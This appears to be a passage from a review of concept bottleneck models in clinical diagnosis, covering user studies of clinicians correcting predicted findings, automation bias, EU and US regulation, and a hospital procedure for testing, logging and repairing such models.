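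In the bird experiment, which is closer to the clinical problem, the simulated person always knew the species but could be wrong about concepts. A program generated the concept answers from the annotators' recorded certainty. Once deferring carried a substantial penalty, a model that could defer both concepts and species was no more accurate than one that could defer only species. Pugnana and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes in the concept answers. In one of their examples, however, the model deferred five of 112 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they still changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

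These results suggest that a system can learn not to rely on people where they add little, but they don't show that deferral would improve a clinic's concept corrections. The method currently assigns the same penalty to asking about one finding as to asking for the whole diagnosis, which would rarely be realistic for a radiologist.

### Unsure answers, second readers and weighted corrections

A system that doesn't learn when to defer still has to handle doubtful answers. The simplest option is an "unsure" button that leaves the model's estimate unchanged. It takes no extra time, and a clinician doesn't have to guess when a finding isn't visible. Collins and colleagues argue that forcing her to guess may be worse than accepting her doubt.

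Asking for a probability preserves more information, but it takes longer and works only if f can handle graded values. Words such as "probably" are quicker, and a hospital can use its own records to assign them numbers. If clinicians who answer "probably suspicious" are right 75% of the time, "probably" can stand for 75%. But replacing the model's estimate with that number can backfire. If the model already puts the probability of a suspicious margin at 90%, a radiologist who cautiously agrees would lower it to 75%.

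A second reader helps most when the first one contradicts an accurate model. In the earlier example, a clinician who is right 80% of the time has a 28% chance of being right in a disagreement with the 91% model. If a second, equally accurate clinician independently gives the same answer, the chance rises to 61%. The second reader must not see the first answer, and the benefit shrinks if the two clinicians tend to make the same mistakes. Since a second reading takes time, it makes most sense for findings that would change the patient's treatment. Disagreement is a useful warning, because in this example the model is wrong in 28% of disagreements but only 2% of agreements.

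The software can also combine the clinician's answer with the model's estimate. If the model's probabilities are accurate and her errors are independent of the model's, the combined logit is

model's logit ± ln(q / (1 − q)),

with a plus if she calls the finding present and a minus if she calls it absent. In the invented breast example, the model's logit for a suspicious margin is 1.5. If a radiologist who is right 80% of the time calls the margin smooth, the combined logit is 1.5 − 1.39 = 0.11, or a 53% probability that the margin is suspicious. The predicted probability of cancer falls from 52% to 26%, compared with 6% when her answer replaces the estimate with a logit of −2.0. If she is right 95% of the time, it falls to 9%.

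Weighting combines both opinions best when its assumptions hold, and it avoids the problem with cautious agreement. But it needs a measured q for each finding, and it overstates the evidence if she has seen the model's estimate and let it influence her. It also limits her ability to correct the model. After a change of scanner, for example, a model may give wrong estimates with high confidence for every margin, and weighting would let those errors partly cancel her correct answers. A hospital that uses weighting should therefore let clinicians replace an estimate outright when they have good reason to, and record when they do.

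## What happened when clinicians and others made the corrections

Very few researchers have studied people overriding concepts while making their own decisions. Koh and colleagues' knee results hinted that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but those results came from simulated corrections. The gains on skin lesions in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* also came from simulated corrections. In their 2026 paper, Bogani and colleagues name only one earlier project that let people edit a concept bottleneck model's concepts and measured how well the people and the model performed together. That project included 12 clinicians.

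### Twelve dermatology clinicians and ten photographs

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) describe that project in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They recruited doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten photographs as either malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

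The model, trained on the SkinCon images, predicted 22 findings such as "plaque" and "scale" and then whether the lesion was malignant. It got 91% of the findings and 88% of the final labels right on its test images, but only 70% of the final labels for the ten photographs. Each finding had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving a slider immediately updated the model's label. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

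Seven of the 12 clinicians moved at least one slider. They made 93 interventions across 32 of the 120 readings, and two of the seven made almost 60 of these interventions. Furby and colleagues classed 48 interventions as error corrections, meaning that the clinician moved a slider once, to a value near 0 or 1. In the other 45, the clinician chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider repeatedly, which suggests that they were unsure or were trying out an override. Only 14 interventions changed the model's label.

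Clinicians who intervened were right on 78.6% of their images, and those who did not were right on 78.0% (p = 0.46). With so few people, the data are compatible with a true difference of about ten percentage points in either direction. The comparison also dilutes any effect of intervening, because it counts all 70 images that the seven interveners judged, including 38 on which they changed nothing.

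A larger study with the same design would still not answer the main question. The clinicians chose whether to intervene, so those who did may have differed from the others in skill, care or confidence. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no group that worked without the model, saw only its label, or saw concepts without being able to edit them. The 12 clinicians together scored 78.3%, compared with the model's 70%, but they might have scored just as well without the model. They also had no patient history and only one photograph of each lesion.

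### Agreement with the model and over-trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with the model's original label 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone and 65.6% of the time when they moved one (p = 0.03 for the difference). The model's accuracy was 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that intervening helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy, while those who did not intervene trusted it too much.

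The causation could also be reversed, since a clinician who already doubts a label has more reason to try the sliders. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test appears to treat all 120 readings as independent, although the same 12 people each read the same ten images.

A clinician can also agree with a model as often as it is right, but in the wrong cases. If she accepts seven of the ten labels, her agreement is 70%. She gets all ten images right if she rejects the three wrong labels, but only four if she rejects three correct ones instead. The most informative figure would be the clinicians' accuracy on the three images that the model got wrong, but the published results don't report it separately.

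Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose to 78.1% after interventions. This figure counts a match with any label the model displayed before, during or after the changes. With only two possible labels, a clinician who makes the model display both is certain to match one. Agreement with the model's final label was 65.6%, the same as with its first.

### More accurate concepts without better predictions

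The clinicians' changes mostly made the concept values more accurate or left their accuracy about the same. But after one to three interventions, the model's final labels were only about as accurate as the originals, and further interventions made them less accurate. Furby and colleagues infer that the model and the clinicians used different concepts to reach a diagnosis.

That may be true, but the study's design allows other explanations. In almost half of the interventions, the clinicians seem to have been exploring, so they may not have thought the values they entered were correct. The sliders also let people enter intermediate values such as 0.6, and it is unclear how well f handled them.

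The model may also have been at fault. In Shin and colleagues' simulations on SkinCon, true corrections increased the error of sequential and joint models. If the model in this study had the same weakness, even perfect answers from the clinicians would not have improved its labels. Entering SkinCon's recorded findings for the same ten images would help distinguish a problem with the model from one with the clinicians' answers.

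### Blackjack players with a good and a bad model

In a second study, Furby and colleagues asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack, a card game in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. From a picture of the cards, the model predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, then suggested a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score.

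One version of the model suggested the right move 98.9% of the time. The researchers trained the other version on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, which lowered its accuracy to 81.3% on the cards used in the study. They divided the players into eight groups of 13. Everyone played one game without the model and then 14 with it.

| What the player saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
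|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player made no edits | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, player made edits | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, no edits | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, edits | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw concepts they could not edit chose the right move more often than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). Editing made no statistically significant difference. Players who edited the inaccurate model's concepts did better than those who could have but didn't, as one would expect if corrections help most when there are errors to correct. But 23 of the 52 players with sliders chose to use them, so the subgroups are small and self-selected. Even the result for visible concepts is tentative, because it comes from a one-tailed test, one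 of several in the study.

Players made 243 interventions, but on only about 60 moves in 728 games. They gradually stopped changing concepts the model had right, but kept making about two interventions per move when it had misread the cards. This suggests that people can learn to aim their corrections at errors, at least when an error is as obvious as a misread seven.

On the moves where players intervened, their choices matched the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and its last suggestion 83.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can therefore lead to over-trust. With the accurate model, the risk was in following its suggestions after an edit. A player who always followed its original suggestions would have been right 98.9% of the time, but players' edits tended to make the suggestions worse. A player could change a concept out of curiosity and then follow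 the worse suggestion. A clinician could make the same mistake after trying out an override if the software doesn't restore the original values.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues designed their experiments to fill the gaps in Furby's. They analysed data from 705 people recruited online, each randomly assigned to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts that the person could edit. In one experiment, 363 people had to separate legitimate emails from fraudulent ones, and in the other, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart.

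Each participant judged ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model's label was right for eight of every ten.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

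In both experiments, people who were shown the model's concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They also scored slightly higher than the model's 80%, which fits the idea that a person and a model can do better together than either can alone. Being able to edit the concepts, rather than only see them, added almost nothing to accuracy.

One reason is that about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow experiment, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. They were aiming at errors but left two-thirds of them uncorrected, even though the researchers had picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. For emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message conveys time pressure, the figures were 22% and 9%.

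Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had edited a concept and 79% when they had not. For emails, accuracy was about the same with and without edits (82% and 83%). When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited, accuracy on sparrows with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This comparison is no longer fully randomised, and the people who edited may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation should also have helped with emails, where excluding participants who didn't edit made no difference. This is a reasonable point, but motivated people may still gain more from examining a bird closely than from rereading an email. The p-value is also only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

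In both experiments, people who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of trust. It may also be a reasonable response to seeing the model's mistakes, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

Editing has produced larger gains where the user is the authority on the right answer. Furby and colleagues cite Mysore and colleagues (2023), who studied a system that recommends documents based on a profile of the reader's interests. Recommendations became 20–47% more accurate when readers edited their own profiles. Readers are the authority on their own interests, but a clinician's judgment of a lesion's margin may be less accurate than the model's prediction.

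### Radiologists who entered their own findings

The reader study of IBUS, the breast ultrasound system by Zhong and colleagues, involved eight radiologists and 300 cases, making it much larger than Furby's study of clinicians. IBUS relies on radiologists for its descriptors, so each reader entered her own for the lesion instead of correcting predicted concepts. The system then showed a probability of cancer, three likely BI-RADS grades (standard categories of suspicion) and a heat map of the regions that had influenced its output.

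Four of the radiologists were junior, with one to five years of experience, and four were senior. They first judged every case without IBUS, then judged the same cases with it more than two weeks later.

| Readers | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with IBUS | Specificity alone | Specificity with IBUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 62.3% | 70.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| Senior | 73.6% | 77.7% | 83.9% | 86.1% |
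| All | 67.9% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 83.6% |

The reported rates imply that 156 of the lesions were cancers. The average reader therefore detected about 106 of them alone and about 115 with IBUS, and raised about one fewer false alarm with IBUS. The benefit varied among readers, with one junior reader's sensitivity rising from 56.4% to 71.8% and another's only from 62.8% to 64.7%.

IBUS alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 70.8%, so the readers did not simply adopt its answers. Senior readers were right in 78.5% of cases without IBUS and 81.8% with it, while IBUS alone was right in 78.0%. This gives some clinical support to the idea that a radiologist working with a model can outperform either alone, though the system differs from the one Koh and colleagues had in mind.

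The radiologists changed their BI-RADS grade in 237 of 2,400 readings. Zhong and colleagues state that 175 of these changes raised the grade of a cancer, but their other figures imply that only 151 did. The number 175 matches the total number of changes in the right direction, which includes 24 benign lesions moved down. The other 62 changes went the wrong way, with 15 cancers moved down and 47 benign lesions moved up. When readers regraded a benign lesion, they therefore made the grade worse about twice as often as they improved it.

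The study can't show how much the concepts contributed to these results. The radiologists entered descriptors only in the second session, and describing a lesion systematically might have improved their diagnoses even without the model. They had also seen every case before. A group that entered descriptors but saw no predictions would have separated these effects from the model's, and a group that saw only the probability of cancer would have shown whether the descriptors helped.

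Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing corrections in a separate exercise. They asked the eight radiologists to review the descriptors that other radiologists had recorded for IBUS and change any they thought wrong. The researchers then reran the system with each radiologist's revisions. Performance rose with some radiologists' revisions and fell with others', but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

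Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the system tolerates disagreement between radiologists. That tolerance also means a radiologist's correction may have little effect, even when it is right. This may be partly because the image acts as a side channel in IBUS. The starting descriptors were also human judgements, so there may have been few clear errors to fix.

In *A concept-based interpretable model for the diagnosis of choroid neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues describe a model that classifies tumours of the choroid, a layer at the back of the eye. They report that it improved the diagnostic accuracy of less experienced clinicians by 42%. That figure reflects the help clinicians got from the system as a whole, so it is not evidence about editing concepts.

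### What physicians do when the advice is wrong

Overriding a concept is meant to protect patients when the model is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, does harm in those same cases. Researchers usually test for it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

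Newer experiments have found smaller effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging chose the right management for 84.0% of cases with a correct risk estimate and 67.3% with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong estimates clearly affected early-stage trainees, but advanced trainees' accuracy remained stable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants reading X-rays saw the AI's decision and a heat map. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students).

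Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, cites evidence that clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. The review also notes that no comparable experiment has tested people performing ultrasound scans.

Explanations could in principle help clinicians recognise bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians. They diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps accompanied those predictions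 as explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between having the heat maps and having the predictions alone was not statistically significant.

Heat maps have also added little to good advice from an AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

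Zhong and colleagues write that readers in the IBUS study changed their grades only when they judged the heat map to be focused on relevant regions. But their appendix shows a cancer for which all eight readers thought the heat map was focused on the wrong region, and all four junior readers changed their diagnosis from benign to malignant, as the model suggested. The model was right, but if it had been wrong, the junior readers' doubts about the explanation would probably not have stopped them.

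### How far these results apply to concept displays

A named concept is easier to check than a heat map. A heat map shows where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was, so a radiologist who sees the edge of a lesion highlighted can't tell whether the model classified it as smooth or irregular. If the display reads "suspicious margin", she can look at the margin and disagree.

The email experiment offers some evidence that seeing a model's concepts helps people when its label is wrong. In those cases, people who could see the concepts but not edit them classified 68% of the emails correctly, while people who saw only the label classified 55% correctly (p = 0.047). The sparrow experiment showed no significant difference between these groups. The participants were not clinicians, and the mistakes came from an ordinary model, not one designed to mislead.

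A concept display also gives clinicians more machine output to accept. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. Both errors could occur with individual findings. A radiologist might accept "smooth margin" although the margin is irregular, or overlook a sign of cancer because the model's list has no field for it. In Bogani's experiments, people left most of the model's wrong concepts uncorrected, although they may have noticed some of these errors.

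Whether clinicians see the model's predictions before or after judging the concepts may also matter. The IBUS readers described the lesion before they saw any prediction, so the model could not influence their descriptors, though it could still influence their diagnoses. Furby's clinicians saw the predicted findings first, which takes less effort but means the model could influence their judgment of every finding. None of these studies compared the two orders for concepts.

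The size of the effect in Dratsch's experiment is unlikely to carry over directly. The suggestions did not come from a real system, and the first ten were correct, which encouraged trust. Clinicians might also behave differently when real patients are at stake. Two general findings seem more likely to carry over: clinicians can follow wrong advice on cases they would otherwise judge correctly, and experience reduces this problem without reliably removing it.

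To measure automation bias for concepts directly, researchers would need to give clinicians some deliberately wrong findings. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar method, in which clinicians received an AI's recommended insulin doses with scrambled explanations, without knowing the explanations were faulty. For breast ultrasound, researchers could reverse the predicted margin on some scans and randomly assign radiologists to see only the label, the label with fixed concepts, or the label with editable concepts. They could then count how many reversed margins each radiologist noticed and how many she corrected, and check whether her final diagnoses were right.

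## Using concept correction as part of clinician oversight

A radiologist who notices that the model has a margin wrong can protect her patient without correcting the margin, by ignoring the prediction and recording her own diagnosis, as she could with any model. Concept correction is therefore useful only where it does something that rejecting the prediction does not.

### Overriding the output, overriding a concept and abstaining

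Overriding the output means replacing the model's final prediction with the clinician's own. This works whatever caused the mistake, even when correcting concepts can't fix it, such as when the model lacks a relevant concept. But the clinician has to know the right answer, or at least that the model's prediction is wrong. The record also contains only the clinician's disagreement with the prediction, so a developer can't tell which step of the model failed.

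A clinician who overrides a concept needs to judge only that one finding, and the label predictor f then recomputes the prediction. She therefore relies on f, which may give the finding too much or too little weight.

A model can also abstain and pass the case to a person, as the Sudoku model did with boards where its confidence was low. This doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, but it doesn't protect against errors the model makes with high confidence. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model abstains, a person has to review the whole case. A concept bottleneck model can instead flag a few findings for the person to check, then predict again.

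Those questions help more when the model has trouble detecting the concepts. A few checks per board clearly saved work when the Sudoku handwriting was hard to read. With legible handwriting, the standard model labelled 79.8% of boards at the required accuracy without help. Checking up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the work saved to only 81.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

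A clinical system can offer all three, but it needs the output override because a prediction can still be wrong after the clinician corrects the concepts, and the clinician must be able to reject it.

### When a correction is worth more than a rejection

Correcting a concept has an advantage over rejecting the prediction only if the clinician finds the concepts easier to judge than the label and f combines them better than she would. The robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues meets the first condition by design, because anyone can see whether a robot has antennae but few people could tell whether it is a Glorp.

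Whether a clinical task meets both conditions depends largely on where its label comes from. If the findings largely define the label, as in knee grading, the model can catch a slip or apply the grading rules more consistently, but it can add little else. Correction is most useful when the label is a later result, such as a biopsy, because f may have learned from thousands of patients how much each finding matters.

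Concept correction is harder to apply when the label is a clinician's overall judgement. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, note that a BI-RADS category can reflect a radiologist's concern about subtle cues even when every individual feature looks benign. Correcting every feature in the list would not capture that concern.

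Predicting through concepts can also cost accuracy, which corrections then have to recover. In the experiments of Harmanani and colleagues, adding a concept bottleneck to an image model lowered its AUROC from 0.935 to 0.918 on breast ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore compare the corrected model with an end-to-end network instead of with its own uncorrected predictions:

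gain = accuracy after correction − accuracy of the end-to-end network.

On the robots with the well-chosen list, the concept bottleneck model outperformed an ordinary model by about four percentage points when given true values, but did about two points worse when the simulated expert answered every question. Its advantage therefore depended on having someone who could judge the findings well.

Most published experiments can't show whether the two conditions hold in a clinic. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs, where correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose.

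A hospital can test the second condition on its own past cases before installing the model. Clinicians read, say, 300 scans with known biopsy results, with the patient's history available as usual, and record both their findings and their diagnosis. The developer enters each clinician's findings into f. If the clinicians' diagnoses are right in 240 cases (80%) and f is right in 252 (84%), f combines the findings slightly better than they do, so corrections may help. If f is right in only 230 cases, clinicians would do better to rely on their own diagnoses and use the list of concepts at most as a checklist.

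### Does editing give only an appearance of control?

A critic can argue that concept editing makes clinicians feel in charge without giving them much influence. In Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, few edits changed the model's label, and Bogani and colleagues found almost no benefit from editing concepts over just seeing them. Furby and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in which people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could choose which parts of the image the model focused on were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

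If a clinician adjusts the findings and accepts the result, a hospital or manufacturer can cite her edits as proof of human oversight. She may then take the blame for a prediction she could barely influence.

This criticism applies to some designs more than others. Harmanani and colleagues' system displays predicted concepts and a written explanation that cites clinical guidelines, but it computes the diagnosis directly from the image, so editing a concept could change the explanation without changing the diagnosis. The team doesn't present concept editing as a feature, but a buyer who saw the display might assume it was possible.

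In a strict bottleneck, an edit has a definite effect that a hospital can measure in advance. The disappointing results also come from particular models and tasks. Nobody has shown that accurate corrections would have improved the dermatology model, so its clinicians may have had controls that could not have helped them. Even when an edit leaves the diagnosis unchanged, it records which finding the model got wrong. A hospital can collect these records to find a fault that affects many patients.

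The critic is right about any model that a hospital has not tested in this way. With a tested model, the clinician has real but narrow control, deciding what f receives but not how f weighs it. The records are plausibly valuable, but none of the studies with people measured their value.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). It also lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Concept correction helps them do some of these things.

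| What overseers must be able to do | What concept correction contributes | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Makes some errors visible | Accuracy figures for each concept, and known causes of failure |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing by itself | Training, and a way of working that limits the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Shows which findings f received | Evidence that the values mean what their names suggest |
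| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Changes the output only by way of f | A separate control for rejecting the prediction |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Changes one prediction | A way to switch the system off |

An editable concept layer is therefore not enough on its own to satisfy Article 14. The Article does not require one either, so a model without concepts could comply in other ways.

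Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the duty concerning automation bias as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, given the evidence that clinicians followed advice they knew to be unreliable.

Hospitals also have duties as *deployers*, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is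 not evidence of oversight. It recommends that organisations be able to name the reviewer, what she has authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where she can escalate a problem. It also recommends keeping a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, a group that includes medical devices. They take effect earlier, on 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the high-risk status of medical devices settled since a political agreement in May 2026. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) had argued for applying the requirements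 through the existing device regulations instead.

The requirements could still change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the later dates, also allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. A separate Commission proposal would go further and, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, move medical devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

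### What American law requires

In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision support software, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance explains how the agency applies the exemption. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

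Named concepts help meet that condition because a clinician can compare each finding with the scan. They may not be enough, since the clinician also needs to understand how f gets from the findings to the recommendation, which is difficult if f is a neural network. A separate condition excludes software that analyses medical images, so the FDA can regulate a model as a device if it reads X-rays or ultrasound scans, even if clinicians can easily check its concepts. A version of f that received only findings typed in by a clinician would avoid this exclusion but would still have to meet the other conditions.

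### Testing each concept before use

A model can pass an overall accuracy test while one of its concepts is unsafe to correct, so a hospital needs a result for each concept. Small error rates also add up. If a model has m concepts and gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently, the share of patients with at least one wrong concept is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ten concepts are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. In the Sudoku experiment, when the accuracy of each of the 27 concepts fell by only a few percentage points, the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half.

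The following tests use the hospital's own past scans, for which a panel has agreed on the findings and the outcomes are known. The pass marks are examples, and a hospital should set its own before it looks at any results.

| Test for each concept | Example of a pass mark | If the concept fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's values with the panel's, separately for each scanner | The 95% confidence interval lies above 85% | Retrain g, or do not use the model on that scanner |
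| Compare clinicians with the model where they disagree | Clinicians are right more than half of the time | Show the value, but do not invite corrections |
| Write in the panel's value for this concept alone | The final predictions improve, or at least get no worse | Disable editing and examine f |
| Write in the model's own answer | Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point | Try other written values, then look for leakage |
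| Override the concept in both directions | The prediction moves as clinicians expect, or they accept the reason why not | Look for a shortcut or a wrong weight |

The number of scans limits how precisely these tests can measure the model's accuracy. If the model is right about a finding on 270 of 300 scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%, so the concept passes the first test. But if only 15 of those scans show the finding and the model detects it in 12, the interval for its detection rate runs from about 52% to 96%. For rare findings, the hospital needs to add scans known to show them.

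Testing corrections one at a time can miss problems that appear only when several are made together. The hospital should also simulate the few corrections a clinician would typically make on one scan, and check that the corrected model does better than both the clinicians' own diagnoses and an end-to-end network.

### Reading the scan before seeing the model's values

In daily use, the clinician can record her findings before the software displays any of the model's. The rules for weighing the two opinions assume that her errors are independent of the model's, and recording first should bring them closer to independence, although this benefit is unproven. Recording every finding would take too long on many scans, so the software can prompt her only for the few concepts its intervention policy selects, plus an occasional one chosen at random.

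The screen then shows her findings beside the model's and marks the disagreements. It should use words such as "suspicious" and let her answer "unsure". Long lists of concepts are a problem in themselves. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32.

After a clinician edits a concept value, the display should show the original prediction beside the new one. It should also show which values she changed, which the software updated automatically, and whether the new prediction crosses a treatment threshold. If she agrees with one of the model's values, the software can keep that value and protect it from automatic updates. She should test overrides in a separate mode that restores the original values when she leaves it. She enters her diagnosis in its own field, which starts empty so that neither prediction becomes the default.

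### One patient's scan

The invented breast model shows how these steps fit together. Suppose the hospital's guideline is to consider a biopsy when the predicted probability of cancer is at least 10%, and the software writes a logit of −2.0 for "not suspicious".

A radiologist reads a scan and records that the margin and shape are not suspicious and that she is unsure about the echo pattern. The software then shows that the model estimates an 82% probability of a suspicious margin, 38% for the shape and 60% for the echo pattern, with a 52% probability of cancer. She and the model disagree only about the margin. She looks at it again, still finds it smooth and corrects the model's margin estimate. The model's estimated probability of cancer falls to 6%.

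The correction has moved the prediction below the threshold for a biopsy, so the software requests a second reading of the margin. A colleague who has not seen the first answer also finds it smooth. The software leaves the model's estimate for the shape unchanged because the radiologist agreed with it. If the software had also replaced that estimate with −2.0, the prediction would have fallen to 3% even though no one disagreed with the model about the shape.

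The radiologist then compares the scan with one from the previous year and sees that the lesion has doubled in size. The model has no concept for growth. She could push the prediction back up by marking the margin as suspicious, but that would put a false finding in the record. She overrides the output instead and recommends a biopsy.

| Item in the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, scanner and time |
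| Her findings before seeing the model's | Margin and shape not suspicious, echo pattern unsure |
| Model's concept estimates | Margin 82%, shape 38%, echo pattern 60% |
| Prediction before correction | 52% |
| Correction | Margin changed to "not suspicious", logit −2.0 |
| Second reading | Margin not suspicious |
| Prediction after correction | 6% |
| Final decision | Biopsy |
| Reason for overriding the output | Growth since last year, no matching concept |
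| Outcome | Left open for the biopsy result |

The log must include both predictions. If it included only the second, a reviewer would see that the radiologist ordered a biopsy despite a prediction of 6%, but not that the model had first misread the margin. The radiologist would seem to have agreed with the model if only the first were logged.

The outcomes of many patients can show whether the corrected predictions are accurate. A single biopsy result cannot show whether the correction was right, because a lesion with a smooth margin can still be cancer.

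### Repairing the model after repeated corrections

The radiologist's correction changed one patient's prediction, but a repair to g, f or the list of concepts affects every later patient. Regularly reviewing the log can show when a repair is necessary. Suppose that over three months radiologists corrected the margin on 12 of 400 scans from an old machine (3%) and on 38 of 200 from a new one (19%). This suggests a problem with the new machine. If one radiologist had made nearly all of the corrections, it would be more likely that she defines a suspicious margin differently. If clinicians often agree with every concept but reject the prediction, f may be weighing the findings badly or the list may lack a concept. Several notes like "growth, no matching concept" would suggest adding growth to the list.

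The hospital can't measure a model's accuracy from corrections, because they include only the errors that people noticed and chose to fix, which were a minority of the errors in Bogani's sparrow experiment. It therefore has a panel read a random sample of scans from the new machine, including scans that nobody corrected. Suppose the panel finds the model is right about the margin on 82 of 100 scans. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 88%, so the concept no longer passes the first test.

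Withdrawing only the margin would be risky, because it has the largest weight in f and no value written in its place is neutral. It would be safer to stop using the whole model on scans from the new machine and keep using it on scans from the old one. The hospital should check a sample of the old machine's scans as well. For a less important concept, such as the echo pattern, the developer could train and test a version of f without it before switching.

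The logged corrections can help repair the model, but they should not go straight into the training data, because some are mistakes and most come from cases where an error was easy to see. A panel can check them first and add scans that nobody corrected. Any change to g, f or the values the software writes creates a new version, and good results from the old version no longer apply to it.

In Europe, a hospital that makes the repair itself also needs to check its legal position, because under Article 25 of the AI Act an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider has clearly ruled out such changes.

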